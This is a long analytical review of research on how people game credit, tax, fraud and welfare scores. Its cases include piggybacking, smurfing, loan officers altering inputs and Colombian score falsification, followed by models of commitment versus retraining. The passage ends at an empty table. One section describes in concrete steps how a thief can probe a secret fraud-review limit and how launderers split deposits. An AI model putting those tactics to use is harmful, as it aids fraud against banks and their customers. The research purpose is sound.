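In 2007 companies began to sell places on strangers' credit card accounts, a practice lenders call piggybacking. The buyer pays a fee, part of which goes to the cardholder, and never receives the card or its number. The account's many years of on-time payments then appear in the buyer's credit file, although nothing about the buyer has changed.

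Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, estimated how much one added account could raise a borrower's credit score. They took 232,467 real credit records from 2003 and added to each an imaginary account that was sixteen years old, with a $15,000 limit, a balance of $1 and no missed payments. They recalculated everyone's score using a 0-to-100 scoring model built at the Federal Reserve. The average score rose by 6.9 points. People with no more than two accounts of their own gained about 19 points, and people whose oldest account was less than two years old gained about 22. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers, the riskiest group, moved up into the next group.

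These are upper limits, because Avery and colleagues chose an unusually good account. They did not try to count how many people piggyback, and thought that credit records might not allow it. More than a third of the people in their sample were authorized users on some account, but most of these arrangements are probably between relatives. On average, they added only half a point to a person's score. Fitch Ratings, a credit-rating agency, looked at mortgages that had gone bad in 2007 and found authorized-user accounts in the files of defaulters who had high scores. This is suggestive, but we can't tell from it how common such accounts were among people who repaid.

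The score makers responded quickly. The company behind FICO reduced the weight of authorized-user accounts, and VantageScore, a rival, leaves them out. When Avery and colleagues made their model ignore these accounts, its result on a common measure of how well a score separates good borrowers from bad ones fell from 57.1 to 57.0. But authorized users with one or two accounts of their own lost about five points on average, and many of them had presumably done nothing wrong. Authorized-user accounts were also more useful for predicting repayment by people with short credit histories than by everyone else.

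Piggybacking still happens. ProSight, an American bankers' association, says it is often deliberate fraud by the borrower and blames it for higher losses on bad debts. *Credit Piggybacking*, a page by Microblink, which sells identity checks, says that many scores now discount an authorized user who shares neither a surname nor an address with the cardholder, and that criminals use rented accounts to give invented people a credit history. Both organisations have an interest in the problem, and neither statement measures how often it happens.

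### Fraudsters and money launderers

A family in Georgia has to wait a year between interviews, but a card thief can try again within minutes. Suppose a card company reviews every purchase above a secret limit between $0 and $10,000. A thief with many stolen cards tries to spend $5,000. If the purchase goes through, he tries $7,500, and if not, he tries $2,500. Each attempt halves the range, so after seven he knows the limit to within $100. He may lose a card whenever he goes over it. If he has few cards, he can start low and go up in steps of $100, which risks only one card but can take up to a hundred purchases.

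Some offenders do not have to search for the cutoff because it is public. A law passed in 1970 requires American banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. Criminals learned to break large sums into smaller deposits, a practice known as smurfing, and in 1986 Congress made this a crime in itself. Banks now also set their own secret alert thresholds, but these may not stay secret, since Jensen and colleagues point to several cases of bank employees who helped launderers.

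Jensen and colleagues looked for signs that criminals had learned a threshold at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. Such a leak should have produced a surplus of payments just below the threshold. They found none among about 50,000 payments of one type and 250,000 of another, all from 2019. In simulations, their method reliably detected smurfing (splitting payments to stay below a threshold) when it affected 0.5% of payments. At 0.1%, it missed the smurfing entirely in the smaller set and detected it only some of the time in the larger one.

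So there was probably little gaming of these particular thresholds, but there could still have been a lot of money laundering. A launderer who doesn't know the threshold may keep every payment far below it to be safe, and the method cannot detect him. He has still changed his behaviour to avoid an alert, but he has to make many more payments than he would if he knew the threshold.

The time people take to learn to game a rule varies widely. Spanish firms were already bunching in 1995, the first year of the €6 million threshold, while the companies that sold places on card accounts appeared 32 years after the rule that made their business possible. Gaming does not always grow once it starts. Bunching in Spain was about as large in 2007 as in 1995.

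A fraud model can also lose accuracy when nobody is gaming it. Spar Nord stopped using one of its thresholds in 2020 or 2021, which let Jensen and colleagues test again whether launderers had been avoiding it. If so, payments should have changed after the threshold was gone. The researchers compared the last month before the change with the same month a year later and found no significant difference, and two months of data gave the same result. When they went back further, payments did differ significantly, but they believe this was because Denmark had been in a Covid lockdown during those earlier months.

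A bank would do better to check its false alarms too, because from the second result alone it might have concluded that criminals were adapting. Honest customers have no reason to make themselves look suspicious, so if the model flags many more of them, ordinary spending has probably changed, as it did in the lockdown. If the model misses more fraud while false alarms stay the same, gaming is a more likely explanation, although a new kind of fraud that the model never covered would look similar.

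Part of the decline may also come from how teams choose a model. A team that tests fifty versions on last year's fraud and keeps the one that scores best has usually picked one that was partly lucky. It will do worse on this year's fraud even if neither criminals nor customers have changed.

### What makes gaming more likely

Spain, Georgia, Indonesia and Denmark differ in too many ways for comparing them to show what causes gaming. Comparisons within one country are more informative.

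The Georgian benefit has other cutoffs, at 57,000 and 60,000, where a household loses 10 lari per member instead of 30. McConnell and Millán-Quijano found no bunching there and no jump in requests for interviews. They explain this with a simple model in which a household asks for a new interview if

p(1 − q)G − qL > C,

where p is the chance that the new score brings a higher benefit, q the chance that the agency catches the household giving false information, G the gain, L the loss if it is caught, and C the trouble of asking. The agency can suspend all payments for at least a year, so L is large. Attempts at 65,000 succeeded about 45% of the time. For a family of four, the first term is then worth about 0.45 × 120 = 54 lari a month. At the lower cutoffs, with the same chance of success, it would be worth only 18 lari, which was apparently not enough to justify the risk and the trouble.

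Gaming also depends heavily on how easily people can change or hide an input. The Georgian households that asked for new interviews reported less livestock, but their reported land and housing quality did not change similarly. Indonesian interviewers usually walk through the home, so they can count the rooms and see the toilet, but a family can hide a television under a cloth. A phone is even easier to hide, but most families have one, and owning it does not mark them as rich. In the American simulation, the rented account moved 47% of subprime borrowers with one or two accounts up to the next group, but only 8% of those who had missed two or more payments in the past two years, because adding somebody else's good record does not remove a missed payment.

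There is less direct evidence on whether people game a score more when they know the rule, and nobody in Indonesia compared a secret formula with a published one. When England and Scotland taxed houses by their number of windows, owners boarded up windows. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that people respond less to modern poverty scores because these combine dozens of facts in a secret formula. They suggest that a simple public rule would distort behaviour more, and give the example of GiveDirectly, a charity that once chose recipients by whether they had a thatched roof. This is plausible, and it fits the experiment by Ebrahimi and colleagues in which most people misjudged a formula with four unequal weights.

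Verification makes it harder to lie about an input. DiGregorio and Paradisi (2022) note that in Italy and Denmark, people may fail to declare more than 40% of the income that no employer or bank reports to the tax authority. But checking one input may only shift the gaming to another. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez describe research on Ecuador, where firms responded to better checks on their revenue by overstating their costs. Small American businesses did much the same when card companies began to report their sales, and their declared profits hardly changed.

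Checks can increase gaming if they apply only on one side of a cutoff. Bunching in Spain was strongest among manufacturers and wholesalers, whose sales to other firms leave invoices that an auditor can trace. It was weaker among shops and restaurants, which sell mostly to the public. The special unit could learn more about a wholesaler than about a restaurant, so the wholesaler gained more by avoiding it. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found no bunching at the revenue limit for a tax break that lowered the tax rate on profits by five percentage points. Many firms apparently cared more about avoiding the auditors than about getting the lower rate.

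## Gaming by the officials and lenders who apply the score

When an organisation uses a fixed score to make decisions, its employees usually still collect and enter the inputs, and they keep some discretion in how they do it. An employee who gains from an approval can therefore game the score herself, even if the applicant is honest and knows nothing about it.

### Loan officers who could not override the score

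*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied 242,011 applications for consumer loans at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. A computer rated each application from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) on hard information alone, and refused it if the rating was worse than the cutoff. Loan officers could not override a refusal or add their impressions of the customer, but they could change the inputs and ask for a new rating. The bank's 5,634 officers asked for 442,255 ratings, an average of 1.83 per application.

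The officers had good reason to try again. Their bonus, which could reach 25% of their salary, depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. Getting a loan past the cutoff earned an officer about 20 times as much as improving its rating by one further step. The bank also ranked its officers at least once a week. It later checked the documents for a random sample of loans, but did not check each loan before granting it. Its official systems kept only the last attempt. A little-used risk management system stored every attempt, but officers were generally unaware of it.

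In May 2009 an officer entered an application for a €4,000 loan from a customer who earned €1,900 a month and owed €23,000. The rating was 12, one step short of the cutoff of 11, and the computer refused the loan. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which improved the rating to 11. She then rejected the application herself and changed the debts to €19,000. When the rating missed the cutoff again, she put the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan. Berg and colleagues chose this case because it is unusually blatant. An officer correcting a typing error would have had no reason to enter €19,000.

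Stronger evidence comes from a change in the cutoff. On 1 January 2009 the bank, worried about the European economy, lowered it from 14 to 11 but left its officers' sales targets unchanged. An application with a first rating of 12 would have passed in December but failed in January. After the change, officers made an average of 0.83 more attempts on such applications. They made fewer attempts than before on most applications with first ratings of 15 or worse, probably because these were now too far from the cutoff to be worth the effort.

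| | Cutoff at 14 (2008) | Cutoff at 11 (from 2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts if the first rating just passed | 2.09 | 1.93 |
| Average attempts if the first rating just failed | 3.23 | 2.76 |
| Defaults among loans at the cutoff rating, one or two attempts | 7.09% | 7.83% |
| Defaults among loans at the cutoff rating, more than two attempts | 12.15% | 10.11% |

Some of the extra attempts may have been honest, since an officer has more reason to look for mistakes in a file after a refusal than after an approval. But if officers had only been correcting mistakes, the last rating would have been accurate, and loans with the same last rating should have defaulted equally often however many attempts they had taken. At the cutoff rating, loans that had taken more than two attempts defaulted much more often within a year than other loans with that rating. Officers might also make more attempts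 for customers with complicated finances, who could be riskier anyway, but then the same gap should appear at other ratings, and it almost vanished two steps above the cutoff.

The details also suggest manipulation. Loans defaulted more often when the officer had made her attempts in quick succession, and when she had lowered the figures for the customer's debts or costs. An officer needs a document to add income or savings, but she can simply leave out a debt. Nearly all the improvement in ratings came from the part of the formula that used income, costs, assets and debts, while the parts that used the customer's age, outside credit score and account history hardly changed.

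In the version published in 2020, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg and colleagues report that manipulation was widespread among loan officers and that those with weak sales manipulated more towards the end of the year. They estimate that the incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points, for example from 10% to 8.5%.

Keeping the formula secret would not have prevented any of this, because an officer could try different inputs until some passed, and she lost nothing when an attempt failed.

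### Colombia's poverty score

Colombia introduced a poverty score in the 1990s to decide who should receive subsidised health insurance and, later, other benefits. The score ran from 0 for the poorest families to 100, and urban families qualified at 47 or below. The national government wrote the questionnaire and the computer program that calculated the score, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the answers. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million people in towns and cities from 1994 to 2003.

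At first, local politicians seem to have timed the interviews around elections. Many people believed that an interview was enough to get the benefits, and the number of interviews rose sharply before the mayoral elections of 1994 and 1997. Camacho and Conover consider this strategic but not necessarily corrupt, since the families interviewed could have been as poor as they said.

Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 on, far more people scored 47 or just below than just above, and the gap grew in the following years. Separate household surveys, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, showed no such break at 47. The split of interviews between poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed about the same, so the municipalities had not simply become better at finding the poor.

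To find out how the scores had changed, Camacho and Conover recalculated them from the recorded answers. Most matched, so whoever manipulated the scores had usually changed the answers and let the official program calculate the scores. In clumsier cases, four municipalities recorded whole-number scores that the formula could not produce, and in another group of eight, most of them after 1998, thousands of families had a score of zero on every part of the questionnaire.

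Camacho and Conover also looked for families in the same municipality and month whose answers were almost identical. In one municipality, about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods had supposedly given interviews on a single day, and all scored 31. Their records listed the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. Nationwide, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar records. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of people in a 1993 national survey, and 91% had given their interviews after 1997.

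These records make up about 2% of the total, but the search could find only crude copying and would have missed an official who altered one answer for each family. Some families probably cheated too, and Camacho and Conover mention stories of people who hid their possessions or borrowed children for the interview. But families in different neighbourhoods could hardly have agreed on 45,000 matching sets of answers, so the copying almost certainly happened inside the municipal offices.

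Camacho and Conover explain it with a model of a politician who wants votes. He lowers the scores of a share p of the people above the cutoff, where

p = ψφRb(1 − F(s₀)) / c.

R is what winning is worth to him, b is what the benefit is worth to a voter, and F(s₀) is the share of people who already qualify. The cost of cheating, including the risk of discovery, is c. Both ψ and φ are larger when a small favour is more likely to swing the result, as in a close election. Releasing the formula lowered c because officials now knew which answers would bring a family's score under 47.

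The data fit this reasonably well. In the six months before an election, the break at 47 was larger in municipalities where the previous mayoral election had been close. When closeness was one standard deviation higher, the break was about 0.18 standard deviations larger, a modest effect. Mayors could not stand for a second term in a row, but they could help their party or run for another office later. The break also tended to be smaller where more people read newspapers and where there were more community organisations, although Camacho and Conover call this evidence only suggestive.

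The Colombian case therefore gives some support to keeping a formula secret, especially from the government's own officials. The break appeared within months of the pamphlet. But a bank clerk who can test one set of inputs after another does not need a pamphlet, and a municipality that ran the government's program on its own computers might eventually have managed without one too.

### When a more accurate formula works worse

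*Targeting with Agents* (Niehaus, Atanassova and colleagues, 2013) shows that when a government adds inputs to a poverty score to reduce its mistakes, the change can backfire if the official who applies the score is corruptible. The extra inputs make the formula more accurate if officials apply it as written, but they also make it harder to enforce.

Suppose a village has 100 households, 40 of them poor, and every household without land gets a benefit card. Thirty of the poor households and ten of the others own no land. The rule makes 20 mistakes, because it misses ten poor households and includes ten that are not poor. But everyone in the village knows who owns land, so the official cannot easily depart from the rule.

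A longer rule also counts livestock, earnings and schooling. If the official applies it honestly, it makes 8 mistakes, missing 4 poor households and including 4 that are not poor. But the neighbours can no longer work out who qualifies, so the official sells cards to 20 better-off households that do not. He also demands bribes from the poor households that do qualify, and 10 of them cannot pay and go without cards. The longer rule now produces 8 + 20 + 10 = 38 mistakes. It beats the simple rule only if the official's corruption adds fewer than 12 mistakes.

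Niehaus and colleagues collected data on rule-breaking and bribes in how officials in India allocated Below Poverty Line cards, which certify that a household is poor and help it get various benefits. Less eligible households were less likely to have a card and paid larger bribes to get one, so the official rules had some effect. But both relationships were weak, and officials broke the rules so often that the cards favoured the poor much less than they would have if officials had followed the rules.

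Some officials might have broken the rules for a good reason, such as helping a poor family that the formula had missed. *Targeting with Agents* therefore also tests whether cards went to people who were poor by measures outside the official rules, and finds at best weak evidence that they did. This matters for the argument about discretion because the officials had in effect taken back much of the decision, yet made little use of local knowledge to correct the formula.

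The Indian data show that rules were hard to enforce, but Niehaus and colleagues did not follow a state that added inputs and then did worse. Asri, Michaelowa and colleagues (2022) come closer to a direct test in *The pursuit of simplicity*, which uses national household surveys from 2004–05 and 2011–12 to compare seven Indian states before and after reforms to the pension for the elderly poor. Some states reduced the number of conditions, some replaced vague conditions with ones that were easier to check, and others did both. Until 2007, for instance, the national scheme required applicants to be "destitute" but gave officials no workable test. After that, applicants had to live in a household with a Below Poverty Line card.

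Making conditions easier to check reduced the share of eligible people who went without a pension, but having fewer conditions had no reliable effect. This suggests that the number of inputs matters less than whether an outsider can verify them. In the village example, the official could sell cards more because of the neighbours' ignorance than because of the length of the rule. Neither kind of reform significantly reduced the share of pensions that went to ineligible people.

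Anyone can check whether a pensioner has a card, but an official had to decide who got one, so the new condition moved part of the problem to that decision. Deccan Herald's *Weed out ineligible BPL card holders* reports that a minister told Karnataka's assembly that 73–75% of the population held a card, although a broad measure of poverty had fallen to 5.67% by 2025. A card that about three-quarters of people hold can do little to identify the poor. However, the two figures use different definitions of poverty, and corruption is not the only possible reason for the gap.

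### Lenders who stopped collecting soft information

Lenders can also make a score less accurate without falsifying any input. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American mortgage lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors, a practice known as securitization. The share of new subprime mortgages sold this way rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. The investors saw hard information, such as the borrower's FICO score and the size of the loan compared with the value of the house, but not what a loan officer had learned by talking to the borrower.

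Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that this removed the lender's reason to ask. Suppose that one in ten applicants with a certain FICO score is a bad risk whom an interview would expose, and that a loan to such a person loses $20,000. A lender that keeps all its loans saves an average of $2,000 per applicant by holding interviews. If it sells a share α of its loans at a price that depends only on hard information, the investors bear that share of the losses, and the lender saves only

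(1 − α) × $2,000.

If an interview costs $500, it is worth the money only while α is below 75%. The real threshold would probably be lower, because the lender also loses the profit from selling the loan when it rejects a borrower.

Lenders did come to rely more on the facts that investors could see. Rajan and colleagues found that the FICO score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates on subprime loans in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. Interest rates for borrowers with the same FICO score also became more alike, especially at low scores, where soft information should be most useful.

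Rajan and colleagues then built a model of defaults from loans issued between 1997 and 2000 and applied it to later ones. For loans issued in 2004, it predicted that about 6% would default within two years, but 13.9% did. For loans issued in 2006, the prediction was too low by 25.5 percentage points. The errors were largest for borrowers with low FICO scores and small down payments. From 2003 on, they were also larger for loans with little documentation of the borrower's income or assets than for fully documented ones.

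The model had in effect depended on human judgment that was not recorded in its data. In the late 1990s, a borrower with a FICO score of 600 had often also satisfied a lender who expected to keep her loan. By 2006, a borrower with the same score might not have satisfied any such lender. The score meant something different because lenders had changed their behaviour, and Rajan and colleagues present this as a case of Lucas's critique. In the version published in 2015, Rajan, Seru and Vig make the stronger claim that lenders had a reason to make loans that looked good on the reported facts even when other information suggested that the borrower was a worse risk.

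Falling house prices explain only part of the error. The model already underestimated defaults on loans issued in 2004 or earlier, even though national house prices had not fallen during the first two years of those loans. About half of the error remained even after Rajan and colleagues re-estimated the model every year and added the later change in house prices in each state, which no forecaster could have known in advance. The average error was close to zero when they used low-documentation loans from 1997 and 1998 to predict defaults on such loans from 1999, before most lenders had changed their habits.

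The evidence that lenders skipped interviews is still indirect. Rajan and colleagues could not observe soft information, and they did not know what share of its loans each lender sold. If more borrowers had started lying about their incomes after 2000, the model would have failed in much the same places.

Re-estimating the model with data from all the years up to 2005 cut its error for loans issued in 2006 from 25.5 to 15.1 percentage points. The model still lagged behind changes in lending, because a two-year default rate takes two years to observe, and by then lenders may have changed their standards again.

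### Whether the same people would do better with discretion

These cases weaken the claim that a fixed score is objective because it uses only hard information. An employee may have entered whatever number they wanted the computer to accept. The number may also have predicted well only because someone was also exercising judgment. An organisation that tests its score on past cases may miss both problems.

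These cases do not show that the same people would decide better without a score. The European bank's officers earned a bonus for lending, and with full discretion they could have approved the customer with €23,000 of debts without altering anything. The score at least confined most of the gaming to applicants who had narrowly failed, and to the inputs that officers could change. Officers paid by volume also inflate ratings based on their own opinion, so using such ratings in place of hard inputs would not have solved the problem. A Colombian mayor with discretion over health insurance could have given it to his supporters openly instead of inventing poor families.

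A score also makes manipulation easier to detect. Camacho and Conover could detect it because the formula had a cutoff at 47 and the false answers were in the records. Berg and colleagues could because one system had stored every attempt. An official who favours her friends by judgment alone produces no break at a cutoff for researchers to find.

The evidence for discretion is better where the person who decides has a stake in getting it right. *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use* (Qian, Strahan and Yang, 2015) studied Chinese banks that delegated authority to individual loan officers in 2002 and 2003. After the reform, the banks' internal risk ratings predicted loan outcomes better. The ratings were also more informative when the officer had worked longer with the branch president who approved the loan. This fits the American case, in which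 lenders apparently used their judgment when they bore the losses and stopped when they could pass them on.

Politicians who trade benefits for votes may sometimes target the poor better than a formula would. *Clientelistic Politics and Pro-Poor Targeting* (2021) examines how local governments in the Indian state of West Bengal distributed anti-poverty benefits, using household surveys from 1998 to 2008. Earlier research had found that politicians there used benefits to win votes and manipulated local budgets. Poor areas still received more than they would have under a formula recommended by a state commission. This seems to be because poor households were more likely than others to reward a benefit with their vote, which gave politicians a selfish reason to help them. In Colombia, a similar wish for votes led politicians to falsify scores. The West Bengal formula used only the demographic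 characteristics of each area, however, so the result is weak evidence of how politicians would compare with a score based on each household's circumstances.

Berg and colleagues conclude that a bank using hard information must either avoid incentives that push employees to misreport it or be able to reliably catch those who do. For the bank in their study, the obvious steps would be to tie bonuses to repayment and to check the attempts its system had already stored. Letting officers override the score would not have changed the bonus or the chance of being caught.

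The people officials serve can also act as a check on them. *Tangible Information and Citizen Empowerment* reports a trial in more than 550 Indonesian villages, where local officials distributed subsidised rice and often gave eligible households less than they were due. Telling these households what they were entitled to raised the subsidy they received by 26%. They learned how much rice they should get, and at what price, without needing to know how the government had decided they were poor. An agency can therefore give people some protection against its officials without revealing which answers would improve their scores.

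## Adapting to gaming or committing to a rule in advance

An honest official with no bonus to earn may still resist gaming better than a fixed score, because she can adapt once people start to game an input. In Frankel and Kartik's model, this kind of adaptation prevents most of the damage from gaming, but a lender does slightly better if it accounts for gaming when it sets its rule and then refuses to adapt.

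### How much adapting achieves

The lender in the model wants to know a trait η (eta), such as an applicant's creditworthiness, but sees only an input x. It gives her

y = βx + β₀,

which is an amount, such as a credit limit, and not a yes or no. The weight β (beta) is how strongly the decision depends on the input, and β₀ moves everybody's amount up or down equally. The applicant's input is

x = η + mβγ,

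where γ (gamma) is her gaming ability and m is how easy the input is to game in general. Gaming ability covers skill, money and willingness to cheat. If the lender gives the input no weight, nobody games it and x equals η. The more weight it gives, the more people game.

This equation follows from assuming that an applicant who raises her input by b points gains βb at a cost of b²/(2mγ), so each further point costs more than the last. She stops at b = mβγ, where another point would cost as much as it gains her.

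The lender's loss is its average squared error, which Frankel and Kartik split into two parts:

E[(y − η)²] = E[(η̂ − η)²] + E[(y − η̂)²],

where η̂ is the best linear estimate of the trait from the inputs that people actually show. E[(η̂ − η)²] is lost information, the error that would remain even if the lender made the best use of those inputs. E[(y − η̂)²] is misallocation, the extra error from using them less well than it could.

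Suppose that creditworthiness and gaming ability each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, and that m = 1. Ana is one unit more creditworthy than average and has average gaming ability. Ben has average creditworthiness, but his gaming ability is one unit above average. The lender can subtract the average amount of gaming from everybody's input, which leaves Ana with 1 and Ben with β. Compared with the average applicant, it should give Ana 1 and Ben 0. It actually gives them β and β², so its squared errors add up to

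(β − 1)² + β⁴.

The average loss over the whole population follows the same formula.

| How the lender chooses the weight | Weight | Lost information | Misallocation | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the input | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ignores gaming | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Adapts until nothing changes | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

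A naive lender estimates the weight from records made before anyone had a reason to game, when the input equalled the trait, so it uses a weight of 1. Ben then games his input up to 1, and the lender can no longer tell him from Ana and gives them both a score of 1. With these numbers, the lender does no better than one that treats everybody as average.

An adaptive lender notices that applicants who show a 1 now have an average creditworthiness of only 0.5, and it lowers the weight. Applicants then game less, the input becomes more informative, and the lender can restore some of the weight. This can continue until the weight reaches about 0.68, where β = 1/(1 + β²). Economists call this state a fixed point. The lender and applicants have adapted to each other, and neither gains by changing again.

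Commitment means announcing a rule and keeping to it even when later data would favour another. The best weight to commit to is about 0.59. Adapting cuts the loss from 1.00 to 0.32 and committing cuts it to 0.29, so an adaptive lender gets about 96% of the possible benefit. This supports the intuition that adapting is much better than keeping a naive score. But a formula that its owner keeps re-estimating can reach the same fixed point as an adaptive official.

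### Why an official with discretion cannot commit

At the fixed point, the lender makes the best possible use of the inputs it sees, so misallocation is zero, and small changes in the weight raise it very little. Lowering the weight from 0.682 to 0.672 adds about 0.0004 to misallocation, but it also gives applicants less reason to game, which reduces lost information by about 0.0064, sixteen times as much. Further reductions recover less information and add more misallocation, and below 0.59 the lender loses more than it gains.

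An official who is free to decide each case as she thinks best may announce that she will use a weight of 0.59. But by the time she sees the applications, the gaming has already happened. If applicants believed her, they gamed relatively little, so their inputs are quite reliable and the most accurate weight for judging them is 0.74. If she wants to get each case right, she will use 0.74. Applicants who foresee this will not believe the announcement and will game more, and she will end up using a weight of 0.68, which is also the weight they expect.

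To do better, the official would have to underuse evidence she knows is useful, and applicants would have to believe that she will. A binding written rule can achieve this, but it removes her discretion over how to weigh the input. An official who never reconsiders her habits is also in effect committed to a weight, though probably not the right one. The best defence against gaming in this model is therefore a fixed score whose designer chose the weight with gaming in mind.

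The advantage of committing stays small when gaming is easier. With m = 3, the loss is 0.60 at the fixed point and 0.56 at the best committed weight. With m = 10, the losses are 0.80 and 0.77. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best committed weight is always more than about 79% of the fixed-point weight when the trait and gaming ability are unrelated.

Commitment can matter far more when people with less of the trait are better at gaming. Frankel and Kartik suggest, for example, that unscrupulous sellers on a shopping site may both buy fake reviews and cut corners on quality. In the most extreme such cases, the fixed point is hardly better than ignoring the input, while the best committed rule is almost perfectly accurate. If everybody had the same gaming ability, commitment would have no advantage, because the lender could subtract the effect of gaming exactly.

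### Competition and other evidence

This assumes that applicants respond to one lender's rule. Suppose instead that there are many small lenders, and one lowers its weight to 0.59 while the others stay at 0.68. Applicants prepare their finances for the whole market, so they game as much as before. The lender's inputs are no more informative, and its loss rises from 0.318 to 0.330 because it uses them less well. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect a competitive market to end up at the fixed point. Moving the market to a lower weight would take a government rule or an agreement among the lenders. A tax authority or a welfare agency has no rivals, so it could commit to a lower weight on its own.

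The model also assumes that an official has no evidence beyond what the score uses. Suppose instead that she forms an impression of each applicant that nobody can game, and that this impression alone would explain 20% of the variation in creditworthiness. In the example with m = 1, she relies less on the input, giving it a weight of 0.65, which also reduces gaming. Her loss is about 0.28, slightly lower than the committed score's 0.29, even though she adapts freely. The two losses would be equal if her impression explained about 15% of the variation.

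So even fairly weak soft information can be worth more than the power to commit, but only if the official gives her impression the right weight and applicants cannot influence it. The lender could also have both advantages by adding her impression to a committed score as a rating, if the rating kept most of its value.

The result can also reverse if the decision-maker values gaming ability itself. A college may want students who are good at preparing for tests, because they may also do well in its courses. With m = 1, if gaming ability counts for more than about 38% of what the college wants to measure, the college should commit to a weight above the fixed point. An employer who benefits from the extra effort people put into a test project also has a reason to raise the weight. A government that cares about what citizens spend on gaming has a reason to lower the weight further.

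For scores with several inputs, Frankel and Kartik suggest reducing the weight most on the inputs that are easiest to game. A credit score should give relatively more weight to the length of a borrower's credit history, and less to her current card usage, than a score fitted only to recent data would. They consider only linear rules, and more complicated ones can usually do better. They intend the model to explain a general point, not to describe a particular market, so the small gap between 0.32 and 0.29 is not an estimate of a real lender's gain.

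### Retraining a score

The owner of a score can adapt to gaming by retraining it, which means re-estimating its weights from recent cases. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes retraining, often combined with secrecy, as a common way for companies to deal with gaming. Each round of retraining takes people's latest behaviour as given and finds the weights that would have suited it best. An official who adapts only to the cases she has just seen does much the same.

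The weight may take a while to settle. In the example with m = 1, a lender that starts with a weight of 1 re-estimates it as 0.50, then as 0.80, 0.61 and 0.73. The swings gradually shrink as the weight approaches 0.68. The lender's losses in these five rounds are 1.00, 0.31, 0.45, 0.29 and 0.36.

If the input is easier to game, the swings may never stop. With m = 3, the weight eventually alternates between about 0.13 and 0.87. When the weight is low, applicants hardly game, so the input looks reliable in the new data and the lender raises the weight. Applicants then game heavily, and the loss reaches about 5.2, five times what the lender would lose by ignoring the input. A lender could avoid this by moving only halfway to the new estimate each time. The weight would then settle at the fixed point of about 0.40. An official or a formula can therefore do worse by overreacting to the latest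 cases than by reacting slowly.

Björkegren and colleagues found a similar cycle when they simulated a score with three inputs. The input that best predicted the right decision was also the easiest to game, and gaming was ten times easier for a random half of the population than for the other half. A standard method gave this input a weight of 3.01. The predicted loss was 0.25, but the actual loss was 4,198 once people responded. Retraining cut the weight to almost zero and relied on the other inputs, and the loss was 1,491. The next round restored the weight of 3.01, and the loss rose to 4,215. After a thousand rounds, retraining was still alternating between two bad rules. A rule that accounted for gaming from the start had a loss of 6.9.

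Björkegren and colleagues chose these numbers to show a case in which gaming does great harm, so the size of the losses means little. A more useful finding is that each retrained rule looked accurate on its training data, so a test on past cases would have missed the problem every time. In a similar simulation, training on all the data so far, instead of only the last round, made the swings smaller, but the rule still took several rounds to settle and ended up performing worse than the one that allowed for gaming from the start.

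Fast updating can also deter gaming that needs time to pay for itself. Suppose a website owner can pay $1,000 for a trick that brings in $300 a month until the search engine corrects for it. If the correction takes a year, she earns $3,600 and the trick is worth buying. If it takes three months, she earns only $900, which is less than she paid. Fast updating does less to deter a borrower who has to pass a credit check only once.

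Lenders often adapt more slowly than the people they rate, because they have to wait for loans to go bad, while advice about unused cards can spread in weeks. Each set of weights stays in place long enough for applicants to respond to it. A lender that knows this can commit in advance to weights that will work well after people have responded. If it only re-estimates the weights every two years, its score is as exposed to gaming between updates as any fixed score, and the lender gets no benefit from commitment.

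When the lender updates its estimates much faster than people change their habits, the applicants are the leaders and the lender responds to them. If applicants could act as one group, they would have a good reason to stop gaming, because the lender would soon subtract any rise in the average input. But a single applicant's form barely affects the lender's estimates, so she still gains by gaming it.

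### An experiment in Kenya

To choose good weights in advance, a lender has to know how people will respond to rules it has never used. Björkegren and colleagues tried to measure this in Nairobi with 1,557 smartphone owners and an app that imitated those of digital lenders, which decide whom to approve partly from how applicants use their phones. By one estimate, 27% of Kenyan adults owed money on a digital loan at the time. Borrowers had already gamed these lenders' scores. Björkegren and colleagues mention a man who studied a lender's decisions for months with thirty SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

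Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid people according to the app's predictions about them, such as whether they had a high income. In some weeks, participants received a payment that did not depend on how they used their phones, so the app recorded their normal behaviour. In other weeks, the app offered each person a reward for one type of behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers chose the behaviour and the amount at random, so they could estimate how much a given reward changed each behaviour.

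They summarised the answer as a cost c for each behaviour, such that a person who receives β cents per action adds β/c actions a week. Texts were very easy to game. One cent per text led a typical participant to send about 29 more texts a week, while one cent per call led to only about two more outgoing calls. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

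For a score with one input, a standard method chooses the constant α and the weight β to minimise the average of

(y − α − βx)²,

where y is the right decision and x is the person's normal behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues' robust method instead minimises the average of

(y − α − β(x + β/c))².

The method replaces each person's normal behaviour with what she is likely to do once the rule is in force. The amount of gaming depends on β, so the method accounts for the extra gaming that a larger weight will cause. Frankel and Kartik's committed lender makes the same calculation, whereas retraining treats the latest behaviour as fixed. The researchers could not know each person's gaming ability when they applied the rule, so they averaged over the range they had estimated.

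These are the two rules they used to guess income:

| Behaviour | Extra actions a week for one cent each | Weight in the standard rule | Weight in the robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
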